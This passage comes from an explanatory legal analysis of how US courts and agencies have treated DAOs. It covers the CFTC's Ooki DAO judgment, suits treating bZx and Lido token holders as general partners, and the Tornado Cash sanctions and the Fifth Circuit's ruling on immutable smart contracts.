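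The CFTC could also quote one of its opponents, Andreessen Horowitz, which had warned in a published guide that people who run a DAO for profit without creating a legal entity may have formed a general partnership. The agency added that a DAO that could not be sued also could not sue anyone, even a thief who had emptied its treasury.

The December ruling settled only that the CFTC could bring the DAO to court. Orrick held separately that the Commodity Exchange Act applied to it, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023). The act applies to any "person", a term that includes associations but that Congress did not define further. On the facts in the complaint, Ooki DAO met both the state and the federal definition of an unincorporated association, so it was a person under the act. The CFTC's enforcement director called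 the decision "precedent-setting", although it does not bind other judges.

The argument could apply well beyond derivatives. The DeFi Education Fund noted that many federal statutes, including the Clean Water Act, define "person" to include associations. An agency that enforces one of those statutes could use the same reasoning against a group that shares a common project but has not formed a company.

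### A lawsuit by chat box

Ooki DAO had no office and no officers who could accept the court papers, so the CFTC submitted them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice on its forum. It then asked the court to accept this as service, the formal delivery of a lawsuit. Judge Orrick agreed in October 2022. The Block's *Judge allows CFTC to serve Ooki DAO members through help chat box* (2022) quotes his order, which treated the DAO as served from September 22.

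The amici asked him to reconsider. The DeFi Education Fund argued that the CFTC was using two definitions of the DAO. The complaint defined it as the people who had voted during a particular period, but to show notice, the agency relied on activity in a forum open to anyone who used the protocol or wanted to build software for it. Nobody had shown that the voters were the people reading the posts.

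The CFTC had strong evidence that the news had reached somebody in the group:

- A thread called "Future of Ooki DAO" appeared on the forum on September 27 to discuss how to respond to the complaint.
- The DAO's Twitter account invited members to join that discussion the next day.
- On October 10 the DAO held a snapshot vote on possible responses.
- By mid-November its channel on Telegram, a messaging service, contained at least 49 messages about the case.

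Orrick found that the snapshot vote helped link the forum to the voters. The DAO's votes grew out of forum discussions, so a post there was likely to reach at least some of the people who governed it. The CFTC did not have to notify all of them, because it was suing the group. Orrick also relied on a 2002 appeals court decision that let a plaintiff serve a business by email when the business had made email its preferred means of contact.

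At a hearing on December 7, Orrick learned from the CFTC that Bean and Kistner still held Ooki tokens. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause* (2022), dated December 12, required the agency to serve both men as token holders or explain by January 11 why it could not. The CFTC promptly served them. On December 20 Orrick ruled that service was complete and described the extra step as a "belt-and-suspenders procedure".

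Serving the founders did little to get the DAO a defense. Their lawyer accepted the papers for them only as individuals, and their settlement barred them from voting their tokens or otherwise participating in the DAO. As a result, neither of the two members the CFTC could name was able to help the DAO decide what to do.

The founders also mattered because they connected the DAO to the United States. A US court can rule against a defendant only if the defendant has enough connection with the country, and Orrick asked the CFTC for more on this point before entering judgment. The agency submitted declarations that, while in the United States, Kistner had worked for the DAO and Bean had advertised its platform on Twitter. It also alleged that other holders had voted from there. Such connections would have been harder to prove for a DAO whose founders were anonymous and abroad.

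### Why nobody came

Orrick wrote that the DAO's absence was a "strategic decision". The DAO knew about the lawsuit and had held a vote on how to respond, so he saw no excuse for its silence. He also thought that refusing a default judgment would leave the CFTC with no way to protect the public.

Kramer Levin thought a collective action problem was more likely. A member who hired lawyers would pay for a defense that benefited everyone, and would also be admitting to holding tokens. In Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the investment firm Grayscale, similarly said that appearing for the DAO would identify someone as a member, and perhaps as liable for its debts.

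Both accounts can be true. The members may have chosen silence together because speaking up was dangerous for each of them. The second account applies to almost any DAO without a legal wrapper. If membership carries personal liability, few members will come to court to argue that it shouldn't, and courts will keep deciding such cases by default.

The DeFi Education Fund had warned Orrick about this in November 2022. It argued that a default was very likely, so the service dispute was probably the only chance to contest the CFTC's theory. If the agency later pursued a token holder, the Fund said, that person could deny being a member, but a court would already have decided that the DAO was an association and had broken the law. Orrick replied that the DAO had received notice and could come and argue the merits. The DAO never did, but Orrick let the amici file another brief in 2023 and heard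 their lawyers before granting judgment.

The amici argued mostly about law. Nobody produced a witness for the DAO or tried to disprove the complaint's account of the trading. The judgment therefore rests on the CFTC's allegations rather than findings of fact.

Orrick also relied on the founders' settlement, but he wrote incorrectly that the founders had admitted operating the platform unlawfully. They had settled "without admitting or denying" the CFTC's findings. They did agree that the agency could treat those findings as true in its other cases, which is nearly as useful to the agency as an admission, but no other token holder had agreed to that.

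### Who owed the money

The court found three violations. Ooki DAO had run an unregistered exchange, acted as an unregistered futures commission merchant and failed to check its customers' identities. The law allowed a penalty of $214,514 for each, and the CFTC asked for the maximum on all three:

3 × $214,514 = $643,542

Orrick granted it, noting that it was much lower than the penalty in another CFTC case, $31.8 million.

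Only the DAO owed this sum. The CFTC had told the court that a judgment against a partnership is not a judgment against any partner. To collect from a token holder, it would have to win a separate suit against that person and try to collect from the DAO's own assets first. In that suit, the holder could raise personal defenses, such as having sold the tokens early or having voted against the illegal conduct. In December, Orrick had written that it was "not clear" the agency could make individuals pay what it was seeking from the treasury, since no single holder controlled that money.

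Orrick also took a broader view of membership than the CFTC, which counted holders who had voted. He suggested that people who held tokens but never voted were members too, because the purpose of holding a token was to be able to vote. He was discussing whether the DAO could be served, so the remark may not govern who has to pay.

In the imaginary lending program from earlier sections, Carla has 10 of the 1,000 tokens. She votes once, for checking customers' identities, and loses. Suppose the investment fund, which has 350 tokens, never votes. Under the CFTC's test, Carla is a member and may owe the program's debts, while the fund owes nothing. If Orrick's remark set the rule, both would be members.

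Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, had made this kind of objection before the case reached Orrick. Mersinger (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger*, agreed that a DAO has to obey the Commodity Exchange Act and that bZeroX had broken it. But she thought that making voters liable was arbitrary and would discourage voting, even by members who wanted their DAO to follow the law. She also objected that the agency had given the public no warning, when it could have proposed a rule on who belongs to a DAO and invited comments.

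Mersinger's legal argument was that Congress had already listed the ways one person can be liable for another's violation of the act. A person can be liable as a principal for an agent, as someone who controls the violator, or as someone who knowingly helps. The Commission used none of these against the founders for the period after the handover. It relied on two contract disputes and a slip-and-fall case, all between private parties and decided under state law. She did not think rules for collecting private debts could support a government penalty.

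Commissioner Mersinger would have charged Bean and Kistner with aiding and abetting the DAO, because they knew what the platform did, set up the DAO to run it, and kept promoting it. This would have reached the same two people without making anyone liable just for voting.

The CFTC gave the court only a partial reply. It said that one commissioner's view is not the agency's legal position and that arguments about individual liability did not belong in a lawsuit against a group. It also listed other doctrines under which it might hold individuals liable, including one for people who run a common enterprise. On the incentive to vote, it said members could have protected themselves with a legal wrapper, which several states offer.

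Mersinger's argument is the stronger one on penalties for ordinary voters, and no court has rejected it, since the judgment did not decide who had to pay. But her alternative, aiding-and-abetting liability, would not reach the DAO's treasury or let a court order the group itself to stop, so the CFTC needed to sue the DAO to get those remedies.

### What the order could stop

Orrick permanently barred the DAO from further violations. He thought more violations were likely because the founders had apparently moved the platform to a DAO to avoid regulation and, according to the complaint, the platform was still running.

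The CFTC also wanted the website taken down. The amici opposed this, and Orrick asked for more briefing because a default judgment cannot give a plaintiff a kind of relief not requested in the complaint. He decided that the complaint had given enough warning, because in it the CFTC had asked for an end to the violations and explained that the public reached the platform through the website. He added that removing the site might be "the only way of ensuring the permanent injunction has any effect". According to the CFTC, the order also covered the companies that hosted the site or registered its domain name.

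Those companies were useful because the court could find them and they had no reason to resist. The DAO's voters were in a better position to stop trading, since the complaint alleged that they controlled the keys, but there was an accountability gap because the CFTC had not identified the people it would need to compel. The founders were easy to identify, but they had created an incapacitation gap by handing over the keys, so penalizing them did not shut anything down.

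Taking down the website left the contracts on Ethereum, and it is unclear how much trading continued after the judgment.

The CFTC does not appear to have announced collecting any of the penalty or suing any token holder for it. The DAO's treasury may have been large enough to cover the penalty, since Kramer Levin cited an unverified website that put the treasury at more than $3 million, over four times the amount owed. But the treasury's keyholders would have had to cooperate. The firm also thought the CFTC might be satisfied with the takedown and the warning to other DAOs.

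### The CFTC's policy since the judgment

For a while the CFTC kept bringing cases over decentralized trading, but against companies. In September 2023 it settled with three of them, Opyn, ZeroEx and Deridex, for penalties of $100,000 to $250,000. A year later Uniswap Labs paid $175,000 because people could use its website to trade tokens that tracked leveraged bets. Because all four were identifiable companies, the agency did not need to decide who belonged to a DAO.

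The CFTC's policy changed in 2025. Caroline Pham, who became acting chairman in January, announced that the agency would stop making policy through enforcement and concentrate on fraud. In April the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge registration violations involving digital assets unless the defendant knew of the requirement and willfully violated it. Pham directed CFTC staff to follow the same priorities. By June Mersinger had left to run the Blockchain Association, an industry group.

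In September 2025 Pham and Atkins, her counterpart at the SEC, said that their agencies would consider exemptions to let people trade derivatives directly with one another through decentralized protocols. bZeroX had gotten into trouble for offering leveraged trading of that sort. Michael Selig became the CFTC's chairman in December, and in January 2026 the agency joined the SEC's program for rewriting its cryptocurrency rules.

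The CFTC would therefore be much less likely to sue a project like Ooki DAO today for failing to register. It might still sue the founders, because Kistner's remarks about regulators are the sort of evidence of willfulness that the April 2025 policy calls for. An ordinary token holder who had never heard those remarks would be at much lower risk.

However, neither the judgment nor the statute has changed, and an enforcement policy does not bind private plaintiffs. Users who lost money on the same platform had already sued the DAO and several of its alleged members in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, and those defendants did come to court.

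## Rulings on motions to dismiss: token holders as general partners

Users sued bZx DAO, which later renamed itself Ooki DAO, for compensation after a theft. They also sued its two founders, two of the founders' companies and two investors, arguing that everyone who held the DAO's governance tokens was a general partner and owed the whole debt. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego let part of the suit go ahead. In November 2024 a judge in San Francisco also allowed part of a suit by a man who had bought tokens in Lido DAO, a larger group backed by several well-known investment firms. Both judges were ruling on motions to dismiss, so they assumed the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true.

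### The bZx theft

On November 5, 2021, less than three months after bZeroX had handed its trading platform to the DAO, a hacker emailed a Word document to one of the platform's developers. Hidden software in the document gave the hacker access to the developer's digital wallet. The wallet held the keys to everything users had deposited through two blockchains, Polygon and Binance Smart Chain, and the hacker took about $55 million. Deposits on Ethereum were safe because the project had already finished its security work there.

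The DAO approved a compensation plan later that month. Part of the compensation was in "debt tokens" that the DAO would gradually buy back. The victims alleged that the buyback would take thousands of years. Nineteen of them, who had lost between $800 and $450,000 each and $1.7 million in total, sued for negligence.

In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California first considered whether the DAO owed its users a duty of care. In California, someone whose carelessness causes another person only financial loss is usually not liable unless the two have a "special relationship". Judge Larry Burns weighed six factors, including how foreseeable the harm was and whether liability would help prevent more of it, and found that they favored the users. Hackers had already attacked the platform three times in 2020, at least once by phishing, and its creators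 had told users not to worry about theft.

The defendants replied that the platform was "non-custodial", meaning users kept control of their own passwords and assets. Burns thought this distinction meant nothing if a hacker with one developer's keys could take everyone's money. He also refused to apply the website's terms of use, because the link to them was in small print at the bottom of the page, below at least eighteen other links, and users never had to click "I agree".

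Burns then had to decide which defendants shared the DAO's liability. He accepted the users' theory that "anyone holding a BZRX token is a partner in the partnership" (BZRX was the governance token), so he checked whether the complaint gave reason to think each defendant had held tokens.

This had some strange results. Burns dismissed Leveragebox, the founders' company that allegedly ran the trading product at the time of the theft, because the plaintiffs did not allege that it held tokens, helped manage the DAO or shared its profits. He also dismissed bZeroX, which had dissolved before the theft. Two investors, Hashed and AGE, remained in the case although both denied ever holding BZRX. Hashed said that the investor was an unnamed South Korean citizen. AGE said that it had signed an agreement for future tokens, but not whether it had received any. Neither offered evidence, and the plaintiffs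 alleged that both had taken part in decisions, which only token holders could do. Burns offered to consider limited discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, to determine whether the two had held tokens.

Burns found that the complaint plausibly described both founders, Kyle Kistner and Tom Bean, as partners, but he kept only Kistner in the case. Partnership can make a person liable for a group's debts, but a court still needs personal jurisdiction over each partner separately. The complaint connected Bean to California only by alleging that he knew Kistner had moved there and discussed business with him. Burns let the users amend their complaint with more facts.

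### Lido and the argument that it was only software

Lido lets people earn rewards for helping to run Ethereum without operating the machines themselves. It pools their ether, and validators chosen by its token holders put it up as a stake. Users get 90% of the rewards, and the validators and Lido get 5% each. The complaint put the pool at more than $30 billion, which would earn Lido roughly $50 million a year.

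Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's LDO tokens for a few hundred dollars on the Gemini exchange in April and May 2023 and sold them at a loss that June. He sued on behalf of everyone who had acquired LDO since December 16, 2022, claiming that LDO was a security that Lido had never registered. Section 12(a)(1) of the Securities Act lets a buyer recover the price of an unregistered security from whoever offered or sold it.

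Samuels had bought from a stranger on an exchange, so he also had to connect the sale to Lido. Chhabria held that someone who solicits a purchase for financial gain can count as a seller. According to the complaint, Lido's staff had encouraged exchanges to list LDO and then advertised the listings and the token's rising price on social media.

Samuels's *Amended Complaint (2024)* named "Lido DAO, a general partnership" as the main defendant. It also named four investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz, Dragonfly and Robot Ventures, because Lido's three founders were hard to reach. One lived in Cyprus, another lived in the Cocos (Keeling) Islands, and Samuels apparently could not find the third. If Lido was a partnership and the firms were partners, each firm could be liable for the full amount of any judgment.

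As in the Ooki case, the court let the plaintiff notify the DAO through public posts. A lawyer's post on Lido's forum, *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint in Samuels v. Lido DAO*, spelled out the "dot" in the web addresses of the court papers because the forum did not allow links.

A proposal on the same forum, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, warned that Ooki had lost its website after failing to appear and that other plaintiffs might use a default judgment against Lido. It added that the investment firms were denying any part in Lido and might seek only their own dismissal, leaving the DAO in the case. In July 2024 the token holders voted to spend up to 200,000 DAI, about $200,000, on Dolphin CL, a Delaware company that would hire lawyers and seek a dismissal. The proposal acknowledged the risk that appointing someone to defend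 Lido would make it look like an organization that could be sued.

Dolphin's lawyers argued that Lido was a set of programs on Ethereum that anyone could copy and run. They said Lido DAO was just another smart contract, so it could not have launched the service or employed anyone, and that its votes were only "polls".

Chhabria rejected this because the complaint described things that people do. Lido's token holders voted on decisions, it kept its share of the rewards in a treasury, and it had hired more than 70 employees. Chhabria wrote that the investment firms "do not have the audacity to argue that Lido is just software". Dolphin's claim that Lido could not have employees because it was not a legal entity assumed its own conclusion. It also did not matter that anyone could copy the code, since Samuels was suing the group that ran one particular copy.

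The argument that Lido is only software describes its contracts reasonably well, but it poorly describes a group with a marketing chief and a payroll. Dolphin's role weakened the argument further, because the token holders had voted to spend the group's money on a company that would argue that no group existed. Chhabria did not mention that vote. He doubted that Dolphin had any right to appear for Lido, since Dolphin seemed to disclaim a connection with Lido, but he considered the motion because Samuels had not objected.

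As in the Ooki case, the ruling left open whether the people who control the money and code can ignore the votes.

### The partnership test applied to a DAO

California defines a partnership as an association of two or more persons who are co-owners of a business for profit. Courts also look closely at whether the supposed partners have a right to take part in management, which is often the best evidence of co-ownership. The plaintiffs alleged the following facts to meet these elements.

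| Element | bZx DAO | Lido DAO |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Token holders and investors acted together through the DAO | Three founders agreed to start the service, and investors joined later |
| Business | Lending and trading with borrowed money | Pooling ether and staking it |
| Profit | The trading and lending products generated profits | Lido kept 5 percent of the staking rewards |
| Co-ownership | Holders controlled the treasury and could vote to pay it out to themselves | The founders planned to distribute revenue to themselves and other holders |
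| Participation | Holders could propose and vote on spending, hiring and goals | Investors advised on the project, voted, or said that they would |

The defendants in the bZx case did not seriously dispute that the DAO was an association running a business for profit. They focused on co-ownership and participation, and the Lido investors mostly did the same.

The defendants argued, among other things, that nobody had agreed to share profits and losses. Lido had not paid its holders anything, and bZx's holders had only the power to vote themselves a payment. Both judges relied on *Holmes v. Lerner* (1999), the California appeals decision behind the rule that a partnership does not require profit sharing. Judge Burns added that an agreement to share profits implies an agreement to share losses unless the partners say otherwise, so the bZx complaint did not have to show that a small token holder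 had ever considered covering the DAO's debts.

The defendants also argued that token holders had too little power to be partners. In the bZx case, they said that votes covered only a narrow set of the platform's settings. Burns replied that partners can leave most of the management to one partner. Dragonfly and Robot Ventures went further and claimed that each partner must have "the power of ultimate control". Chhabria found no such rule in California law. The partnership as a whole must control the business, but each partner needs only a right to take part. This must be correct, since otherwise three people with equal control could not be partners.

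Co-ownership is a harder question. Shareholders in an ordinary company can also vote, hope for dividends and sell their shares, but this doesn't make them liable for the company's debts. They are protected because the company is registered under a statute, and California's partnership law excludes associations formed that way. Holders of an unregistered DAO's tokens can have much the same rights without that protection.

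The bZx defendants called this a "radical expansion" of partnership law. Burns disagreed because the people behind bZx could have registered the DAO as a limited liability company and chose not to. He quoted Kistner's remark about making the project "future-proof" against regulators, and cited a 1931 California case on courts' dislike of partnerships that want the benefits of business without its liabilities. This is a fair answer to the founders, who made that choice, but less fair to someone who bought tokens later and may never have heard the remark.

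Dolphin argued that Lido's registered companies showed an intention to use a different legal form. But according to the complaint, the companies ran a website and repeatedly denied controlling Lido, so they would be of little use as its legal wrapper.

### Tokens that anyone can buy

The defendants had a better argument about how people join and leave a DAO, which looks more like trading stock than joining or leaving a partnership. In California a new partner needs the consent of all existing partners, and a partnership must usually buy out a partner who leaves. Anyone with an exchange account can buy LDO without Lido's permission, and a holder can leave by selling to any willing buyer.

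Chhabria answered that these are default rules, which apply only if the partners haven't agreed, even tacitly, on something else. Lido's founders had set it up so that people could join and leave by trading tokens, so it was reasonable to infer that they had agreed to replace the default rules. Chhabria left open, until there was more evidence, whether the founders had instead agreed to admit only people who bought many tokens, or only firms they had picked.

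This reasoning is hard to fault legally, because partners can agree in advance to accept newcomers, but it is more of a guess about what happened at Lido. Three people who design a token so that it trades freely may have agreed to admit every buyer as a partner, or may never have thought of buyers as partners. The statute requires some people to have associated as co-owners, even if they did not intend a partnership, and Samuels will need more than the token's design to show that a particular firm did so.

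Because the token trades freely, there is also a worry, mentioned on Eric Goldman's blog, that a buyer might take on old debts. Chhabria partly answered it in a footnote, noting that under California law a new partner may not be personally liable for what the partnership did before that partner joined. If Paradigm became a partner in April 2021, it would have a defense for anything Lido did in 2020. That defense would be little help against Samuels, who bought his tokens in 2023, after all the named firms had invested.

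### Holding, voting or managing

The cases differ on which token holders are partners. In the bZx ruling, holding a token was enough. The CFTC counted holders who had voted. Samuels's theory covers only people able to take a meaningful part in running the business, which in his view excludes most small holders.

In the imaginary lending program from earlier sections, Ana and Ben have 200 tokens each, an investment fund has 350, and Carla has 10 and votes regularly. Another user received one free token and never voted. Under the bZx rule, all five are partners. If the fund has never voted, the CFTC's test covers Ana, Ben and Carla but not the fund, the largest holder. Under Samuels's theory, Ana and Ben are partners and Carla probably isn't, because her 10 votes rarely matter. The fund is a difficult case because it could decide many votes but has never tried to.

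Samuels had a practical reason to draw the line where he did. He had owned LDO himself, so a rule that made every holder a partner would have made him a partner in the group he was suing. The defendants argued that he was as responsible as anyone else, but Chhabria disagreed because nothing suggested that Samuels had helped to run Lido. The same problem had come up in the bZx case, where the complaint said that none of the victims held "meaningful stakes" of BZRX. The defendants took this to mean that the victims held some. Burns accepted that anyone with tokens at the relevant time would be liable under the users' own theory, but thought the phrase could also mean that the victims had none.

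A rule that makes the victims of a theft liable for it is probably too broad. It would also cover people who cannot take part, since, according to the Lido complaint, customers of some exchanges cannot vote the LDO they hold there. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) notes that the bZx view is "not unanimously held".

The participation test avoids these problems but is much vaguer. Chhabria applied it firm by firm:

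- Paradigm had bought 100 million LDO, a tenth of all the tokens. Lido's website said that it contributed to research and wrote code, and an outside investment firm credited it with guiding Lido's development.
- Andreessen Horowitz had bought $70 million worth of LDO and announced that it would be a "governance participant". It had also given its opinion, at least once, on what Lido should focus on.
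- Dragonfly, which Chhabria called a closer call, had bought $25 million worth and then used its votes to help approve a sale of more tokens to itself. It said that it looked forward to being more active in governance.
- Robot Ventures had joined other buyers in a purchase of 30 million LDO. Lido had called it a key strategic partner, and one of its founders had publicly praised Lido.

Samuels did not allege that Robot Ventures had voted, given advice or promised to do either. He asked Judge Chhabria to assume that it had the same role as the other firms because Lido had recruited it for similar reasons. Chhabria refused and dismissed Robot Ventures from the case, though he said Samuels could ask to bring it back if the evidence showed that it had been active.

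DL News quotes a post on X by Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, saying that under the ruling "any DAO participation (even posting in a forum)" could be enough to make members liable for what others did. His firm was a defendant. DL News also reports a reply that such reactions were "overblown".

The dismissal of Robot Ventures is good evidence against Jennings's reading. The firm had bought tokens and had a publicly announced relationship with Lido, and its founder had praised Lido in public, but together these facts were not enough to keep the firm in the case. A small holder who posts a comment on a forum has done less in every respect that mattered to Chhabria.

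But Jennings has a point about large holders. Andreessen Horowitz had to stay in the case partly because of a few public statements, including an opinion about Lido's direction. The size of its investment made it reasonable to infer that it could influence the outcome, so its statements carried more weight than Carla's would. A cautious fund might decide to buy the tokens and say nothing, which is what Summer Mersinger, the dissenting CFTC commissioner, had feared a voting test would encourage. Jennings's warning that any participation might be enough fits the bZx ruling better, though under that ruling holding the tokens would be enough even without a forum post.

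Neither judge has solved a problem raised on Eric Goldman's blog, how to separate the partners from other token holders who have a say in governance. A holder's influence becomes meaningful somewhere between Carla's 10 votes and Paradigm's 100 million LDO, but no court has said where. Even within the Lido case, the line could move once the court has considered the evidence.

### How few people hold the votes

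The participation test is easiest to apply if a handful of holders make the decisions, and most of the research suggests that they do. Analytics firm Chainalysis reported in 2022 that in several of the ten major DAOs it examined, fewer than 1 percent of token holders had 90 percent of the votes. A 2023 ETH Zurich study of 21 DAOs also found that voting rights were highly concentrated.

Lido started similarly. Its founders created one billion LDO, put 36 percent in the treasury and divided the other 64 percent between themselves and early investors. Samuels alleges that these insiders still own most of the tokens. Low turnout makes a large holding more powerful. The vote to hire Dolphin passed with 51.2 million LDO, about 5 percent of the supply. A holder with the 100 million LDO that Paradigm bought in 2021 could have cast nearly twice that many votes alone.

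These figures support the idea that a few parties could govern a typical DAO, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can identify those parties. Researchers count blockchain addresses, and one person can use many of them, while a single address may belong to an exchange holding tokens for thousands of customers. The concentration can therefore be higher or lower than it looks. Samuels could name Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly because they and Lido had publicized their investments. He had no such list for the other large holders, and Chhabria noted that their identities were unclear.

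### The Lido case since November 2024

Chhabria allowed discovery to begin immediately and set a scheduling conference for December 6, 2024. The latest step in the coverage listed at Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* (2023) came in January 2025, when the law firm Susman Godfrey asked to become co-lead counsel for the investors. The court does not appear to have ruled on the merits. Lido's token holders seem to have had trouble following the case. The forum thread about hiring Dolphin ends with several of them asking for news and getting no answer.

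Samuels therefore still has to prove that Lido is a partnership, that the three remaining firms belong to it, and that Lido solicited purchases of LDO. The defendants may also dispute that LDO is a security, which Chhabria observed in 2024 nobody had seriously denied. The SEC has since taken a much narrower view of when governance tokens are securities. Its view does not bind a judge, but it gives the defendants a reason to contest the point. If they won on it, Samuels's claim would fail even if they were all partners, because partners owe only what the partnership owes.

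## Cases about software that cannot be switched off: Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a service on Ethereum that hides the link between the sender and the recipient of cryptocurrency. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up their power to change its core programs, and nobody has been able to alter or remove them since.

In the Ooki case, the CFTC could argue that a group of voters held the administrator keys. The core of Tornado Cash has no keys, so the US government sanctioned the service and prosecuted the people who built it. An appeals court rejected the sanctions. The US prosecutions have led to one conviction, in New York, which followed an earlier conviction in the Netherlands.

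### Sanctions against a program

On August 8, 2022, the U.S. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added Tornado Cash to its list of blocked persons. Americans may not deal with anyone on the list, and any property a listed person has in the United States is frozen. The Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) put the amount laundered through the service since 2019 at more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team. The $7 billion seems to be everything that had passed through the service, lawful or not. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, linked about $1.5 billion of it to crime.

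OFAC's sanctions list normally contains people, companies and ships. Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022) points out that OFAC had never listed a software protocol that was not an entity. The August listing covered a website, an address for donations and 37 smart contracts. In November OFAC replaced it with a longer listing that described Tornado Cash as an organization acting through its DAO.

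The Tornado Cash DAO had real but limited power. According to the appeals court's later opinion, holders of its 1.5 million governance tokens could approve new projects and change some optional features, but not the core programs. Most holders had never registered to vote.

The sanctions also affected people who had done nothing wrong. Users with money in Tornado Cash had to ask OFAC for a license to withdraw it. Someone used the service to send small sums to celebrities, who could not refuse them and were technically receiving forbidden payments. Six users sued, with backing from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. One had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine because he feared Russian hackers would trace the donation to him. Another had started using it after a stranger connected his cryptocurrency to his home address.

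### Why the court said nobody owned the code

The trial judge in Texas sided with the Treasury. On November 26, 2024, a three-judge panel of the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024).

The main statute was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. To defend the listing, the Treasury needed a foreign person or entity, some property, and an interest connecting them. The court considered only whether there was any property and found none.

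The Fifth Circuit began with the ordinary meaning of "property", which is something a person can own, control and exclude others from. More than 1,100 people had taken part in the 2020 event that ended the developers' control over at least twenty of the Tornado Cash programs. After that, nobody could change or delete those programs or shut anyone out. Judge Willett observed that even the sanctions had not stopped the North Korean hackers from retrieving their money.

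The Treasury then relied on its own regulations, which count "contracts of any nature" and "services of any nature" as property. Willett answered that a contract needs at least two parties, and that a user who sends money to an unchangeable program has no other party to contract with. The trial judge had compared the programs to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with coins, but a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it. The court took "services" to mean human effort, and called the programs tools that people use in providing a service.

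The Treasury's best comparison was with patents and copyrights, which can be blocked even though they are intangible. It said that Tornado Cash profited from its programs as an inventor profits from a patent. Willett replied that a patent has an owner, and that the fees came from a separate program that the developers could still change. The Treasury had no evidence that any foreign national had collected the fees.

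The Fifth Circuit's reading of an old statute is careful, but it rewards developers for giving up control. If hackers laundered money through the imaginary lending program from earlier sections while Ana and Ben still held the administrator keys, the Treasury could argue that the program is property. If Ana and Ben had destroyed the keys, the court's reasoning would protect the program, even though it would be harder to stop and just as useful to the hackers. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) notes that some laws on DAOs require their programs to stay upgradable, which may bring them back within reach of sanctions. The court acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of its ruling and said that fixing them was a job for Congress.

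The ruling is stronger legal authority than anything in the Ooki or Lido cases. It came from an appeals court, so it binds federal trial judges in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it rested on the agency's own record instead of untested allegations. But it is narrow, because the court said nothing against sanctions on programs that somebody can still change, and it expressly left open whether Tornado Cash, as a group run by a DAO, was an "entity" that the Treasury could list. Judges elsewhere may also disagree. A federal judge in Florida upheld the same sanctions in 2023, and the appeal ended without a ruling.

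### The Treasury gives up the listing

The Treasury did not ask the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling. On March 21, 2025, it removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list, citing "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. It removed every address, including those of the changeable programs that the ruling had not protected.

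The government then told the trial court that the case was moot. According to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, the government also stressed how little the Fifth Circuit had decided, and the users objected that OFAC could not avoid a judgment this way. If the court had dismissed the case as moot, nothing would have prevented a new listing. In April, Judge Robert Pitman agreed with the users, declared the listing unlawful and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

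No one disputes that a person can be sanctioned, and OFAC (2025) kept sanctions on one person, Roman Semenov, who is one of the three main developers. It did drop one of the two grounds for sanctioning him.

### How much the sanctions reduced use

The companies around Tornado Cash obeyed the listing while it lasted. Its website went offline within days. GitHub, where the developers kept their code, took the code down and suspended their accounts. Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze the tokens held at the listed addresses. OFAC had also warned cryptocurrency firms to treat all such services as high-risk, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About OFAC Sanctioning Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), so an exchange had good reason to turn away any customer whose money had been through one.

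Chainalysis calculated that the amount flowing into Tornado Cash fell 68 percent in the 30 days after the listing. In a staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Brownworth and colleagues (2024) used Ethereum's public records to compare activity before and after the sanctions. They found an immediate and lasting drop in transaction volume and user diversity. Cristodaro and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, and found the same sustained decline. They also found that use recovered only partly after the delisting in March 2025.

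These comparisons are good evidence that use fell, but weaker evidence that the sanctions alone caused it. Dutch police arrested one of the developers two days after the listing, and cryptocurrency prices were already well below their 2021 peak. Use may have recovered only weakly after the delisting because former users had found other services, or because they still feared that an exchange would reject their money.

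The sanctions had less effect at the level where transactions are added to Ethereum. Brownworth and colleagues also studied the parties that assemble its blocks and choose which transactions to include. Many refused to include anything involving the listed addresses, and the tracking site MEV Watch found that almost four in five new blocks were filtered this way in November 2022. But a transaction needs to get into only one block. If one block in five will include it, the average wait is five blocks, or about a minute, since Ethereum adds a block every twelve seconds. By February 2023, fewer than half of new blocks were filtered.

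*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) offers one of two ways to read the episode. It takes the case as proof that punishment had "no causal purchase on the running code", and so as a clear example of an incapacitation gap. North Korea's use of the service, which mattered most to the Treasury, is good evidence for this. Reuters reported in May 2024 that, according to United Nations sanctions monitors, North Korea had put $147.5 million in stolen cryptocurrency through Tornado Cash that March. Elliptic thought the hackers had returned because police had seized a rival service, Sinbad, which had operators and servers they could target.

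On the other reading, the sanctions worked, because most people never deal with a smart contract directly. They use a website, an exchange and a digital wallet, all run by companies with lawyers. The Ooki court relied on the same dependence when it ordered a website taken down. The decline in ordinary use also made the service worse for criminals. Willett explained that it hides each user among the others, so it works less well with fewer users. If users fell as much as deposits did, a group of 1,000 would have shrunk to 320.

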